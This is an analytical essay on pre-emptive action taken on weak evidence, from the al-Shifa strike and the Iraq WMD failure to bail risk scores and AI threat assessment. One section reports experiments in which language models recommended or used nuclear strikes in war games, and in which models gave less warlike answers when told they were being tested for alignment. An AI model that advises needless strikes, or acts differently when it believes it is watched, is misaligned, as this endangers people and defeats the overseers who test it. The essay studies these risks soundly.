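On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. US officials said the factory was producing EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX.

The main physical evidence for the strike was one soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the sample was supposedly two months old at the time of the strike and that analysts had tested it a month after collection. That left about a month to take a second sample before the strike. An official said that the United States had seen no commercial products from the plant, but The Independent reports that journalists reached the site within hours and found facts that undermined the American account.

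A correct identification of a chemical in the laboratory can still lead to a wrong conclusion about where it came from. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a factory makes EMPTA, and the test gives the right answer 99% of the time. A positive result raises the chance to 92%. But that 99% covers only errors in the laboratory. If there is also a 10% chance that soil from a harmless factory would test positive because of contamination or a mix-up, a positive result raises the chance to only about 50%.

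Political leaders chose to strike the factory without waiting for better evidence. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he had thought about what would happen if they spared the factory and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. Officials who set thresholds for automated systems have the same reason to fear a miss more than a false positive.

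The 9/11 Commission said that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment, though President Bill Clinton and his senior advisers still stood by it. According to The New York Review of Books, later court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, partly supports the claim that the group was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. The testimony doesn't show that the group used the Al-Shifa factory. Al-Shifa was probably a false positive, but the case is less certain than that of the Japanese Americans.

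Software that treated the laboratory result as a verified fact would repeat the error, and officials who saw a score of 92% would not see that it rested on a guess. A rule against strikes based on a single physical sample could have reduced the risk, though officials could adopt that rule without a computer.

### Iraq's missing weapons

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They found no stockpiles. The WMD Commission (2005), which President George W. Bush had appointed, concluded that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

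In its report, quoted by Time, the commission called most of the data "either worthless or misleading". It also criticised the agencies for serious errors of analysis and for not making clear how much rested on assumptions. It said the president's daily briefings had overstated the case by using attention-grabbing headlines and repeating questionable data.

Counting the same evidence more than once can make an analyst far too confident. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapons programme exists, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't. The analyst's estimate should rise to 43%. If four reports repeat the same informant's story and the analyst counts each as new evidence, the estimate rises to 95%.

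The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. But it had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which did examine political decisions, concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

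An automated score could repeat errors in its data, count copied reports several times, and hide old assumptions in its weights. Good software might reduce double counting by tracing every report to its original source, if the agencies recorded the source honestly. But even a perfect estimate of the chance that Iraq had weapons could not have settled whether to invade, since that decision also depended on the harm of a war and on the alternatives.

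### What "one percent" leaves out

The best-known argument for acting on weak evidence comes from the same period. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting at which Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to a passage Suskind read on PBS, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when it responded.

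This is partly right, because a large enough loss can justify acting on a 1% chance. But setting p to 1 in the earlier rule for acting, (1 − p)H < peL, makes the left side zero, which removes the harm to innocent people from the calculation. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage and acting would certainly stop it, a real 1% chance justifies up to about $10 million of harm to a harmless target, but treating that chance as a certainty would justify any amount.

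Washington Monthly points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as certain. Nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, so officials still have to choose which threats to act on. The magazine interprets the one percent doctrine as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis.

An automated system can have the same effect without anyone adopting the doctrine. If it issues an alert for a 1% chance of a threat but leaves out the probability, the people who respond may treat the threat as certain.

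### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

These cases show how pre-emptive decisions go wrong, but not how often. Inquiries investigate disasters, while a successful action may stay secret and leaves little evidence because the attack did not happen. The cases also exclude mistakes that nobody discovered. The air-defence cases described earlier have the same limitations.

Suppose governments take 100 pre-emptive actions and 20 are wrong. If the public learns of 15 of the wrong ones and five of the right ones, 75% of the known cases are failures. That figure would also be 75% if 60 of the 100 actions were wrong and the public learned of the same number of each kind. Historians could narrow the range of possible error rates by sampling secret files at random, but they rarely have access to them.

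Even a reliable human error rate would not settle the question, because software might do better with the same evidence.

### When a score beats a judge

The best-known evidence that it can is a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which used records of more than 550,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about three quarters of them before trial, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court.

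The researchers trained gradient boosted trees to estimate each defendant's risk of missing court. This type of model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones.

The researchers got around the problem of selective labels by using the fact that judges differ in strictness but receive similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the model "jail" the riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and counted the missed court dates among the rest. Everyone in this pool had been free, so the outcomes were known. For defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

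In one simulation, following the model cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another, it cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, explain that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, and that the stricter ones jailed additional people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the highest-risk defendants.

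Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that algorithms and members of the public predicted reoffending about equally well under the conditions of an earlier experiment. The algorithms did better on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when people did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges and watchlist officials seldom get such quick feedback.

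But a better prediction may not lead to a better decision. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, judges followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. A related analysis found that the score's own recommendations produced more false positives than the judges did. The trial tested a simpler tool than Kleinberg's model, so it doesn't refute the simulation. But it is a reason not to expect the full simulated gain in a real court.

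### Missing court is not like attacking an aircraft

The New York data contained roughly 60,000 missed court dates. A court records each one within weeks or months, and there is little dispute about whether it happened. Attackers, by contrast, are very rare, and they have a strong reason to change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for.

Suppose a score flags 60% of the people who will do what it predicts and 20% of those who won't. If 15% of defendants miss court, about 35% of the defendants it flags will miss court. If one traveller in a million plans an attack, about one in 333,000 of the travellers it flags will be planning one.

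Such a score is also much harder to test. If a test includes only three attackers and the software catches all of them, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The bail study is therefore good evidence that statistics can beat human judgment where an agency sees many outcomes. It is much weaker evidence about terrorism, and it may be most relevant to common problems such as payment fraud.

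### Asking language models whether to strike

Language models can assess a threat without data on thousands of past attacks, so agencies might use them for the rare threats on which an ordinary score has too little data. Recent experiments have tested how these models assess threats and under what conditions the models would attack.

*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared models' judgements of how urgently organisations should deal with software vulnerabilities with reference answers. It found that every model overstated the urgency more often than it understated it. This resembles the caution of an official who fears missing a real threat, though it may have a different cause.

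Experiments on war have no correct answers against which to measure a model's errors. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

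Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of those with one. The deadlines applied only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It did so once, by the fourth turn of a game in which each side feared the other would strike first.

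In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested a simpler decision. Nine models advised a fictional country that could destroy a rival without risking retaliation. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary. Each model answered 30 times in each language. In English, four models recommended launching every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

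In Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero. In a follow-up with English instructions, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Whether the model recommends destroying a target can therefore depend on something unrelated to the target, such as language.

A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 responses from eight models, asking each question five times. In crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of responses, though strikes alone made up less than 2% for every model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of these questions.

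In otherwise identical situations, the models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. But an agency would need to check whether its model treats people differently by nationality without good reason.

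Safety tests may make models look more restrained than they are in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began by stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Scores fell for all 20 models. An agency should therefore also test its model with prompts that look like ordinary work.

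None of the war experiments measures a false-positive rate, because none sets in advance, without telling the model, whether the opponent will attack. Some also reward aggression. Touchent prompted the model with the statement that its leaders expected it to win. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, a successful nuclear launch ended the match, and in all 46 nuclear matches only the winner launched. These models may have been trying to win more than judging a threat.

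The results are more worrying for actions that the rules of war forbid whatever the player's aim. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that every model it tested selected some civilian targets in simulated conflict. A better experiment on pre-emption would give models realistic files on opponents, only some of whom were about to attack, and count both false positives and false negatives.

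### One mistake at every site

People who work separately sometimes make the same mistake. Intelligence services in several countries were wrong about Iraq's weapons, partly because they relied on some of the same sources. Software can make shared mistakes much more common, because thousands of organisations can use the same model. Michigan's benefits software made tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings in that state alone.

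Suppose ten agencies screen the same 100,000 harmless people and each wrongly flags 1% of them, for a total of 10,000 false alerts. If the agencies make mistakes independently, about 9,600 people get at least one false alert, and only about 11 get three or more. If all ten use the same model and data, every agency flags the same 1,000 people. The average number of false alerts per person is unchanged, but someone turned away by one bank or airline can no longer go to another.

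*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical result that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judgments would.

Models from different companies may share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

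That figure probably overstates the problem. The study calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if neither had learned anything from the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that a claim of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway.

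*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested language models on finding cyberattacks in computer logs and examined 19 false positives shared by at least four models. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or other system objects. Four of the 19 involved activity that was hard to classify without more context, so some of the shared errors may be due more to missing evidence than to shared habits.

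A second opinion from another model may therefore add little, like the overlapping tests in the airport example. An advantage of shared errors is that fixing the model can correct them everywhere at once. But someone must first notice the pattern, and agencies that all reach the same wrong answer may take their agreement as proof that they are right.

The table sorts the features of past errors, and of automated systems, by how far the analogy holds.

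| Feature | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats are rare | Yes | The arithmetic is the same for people and software |
| False, outdated or copied records | Yes | Software often starts from the same files |
| Fear of a miss | Yes | Officials still choose the threshold and the action |
| Prejudice against a group | Yes, in a less visible form | Surnames or places can stand in for ancestry |
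| Hidden assumptions | Yes, unless designers expose them | One number can combine evidence with guesses |
| The share of famous human decisions that were wrong | No | The list leaves out successes and undiscovered errors |
| Inconsistent human judgment | Only partly | A fixed score treats identical files alike, but a language model may not |
| Better predictions of missed court dates | Not to rare attacks | There are too few attacks to learn from, and attackers adapt |
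| The same error at every site | Largely new in scale | Many agencies can use one model |
| Advice that changes with the language of reasoning | New | Some language models recommend a strike in English but not in Japanese |
| Rerunning a decision with one fact changed | New, and useful | Auditors can test the cause of an alert if the agency keeps the data and software |
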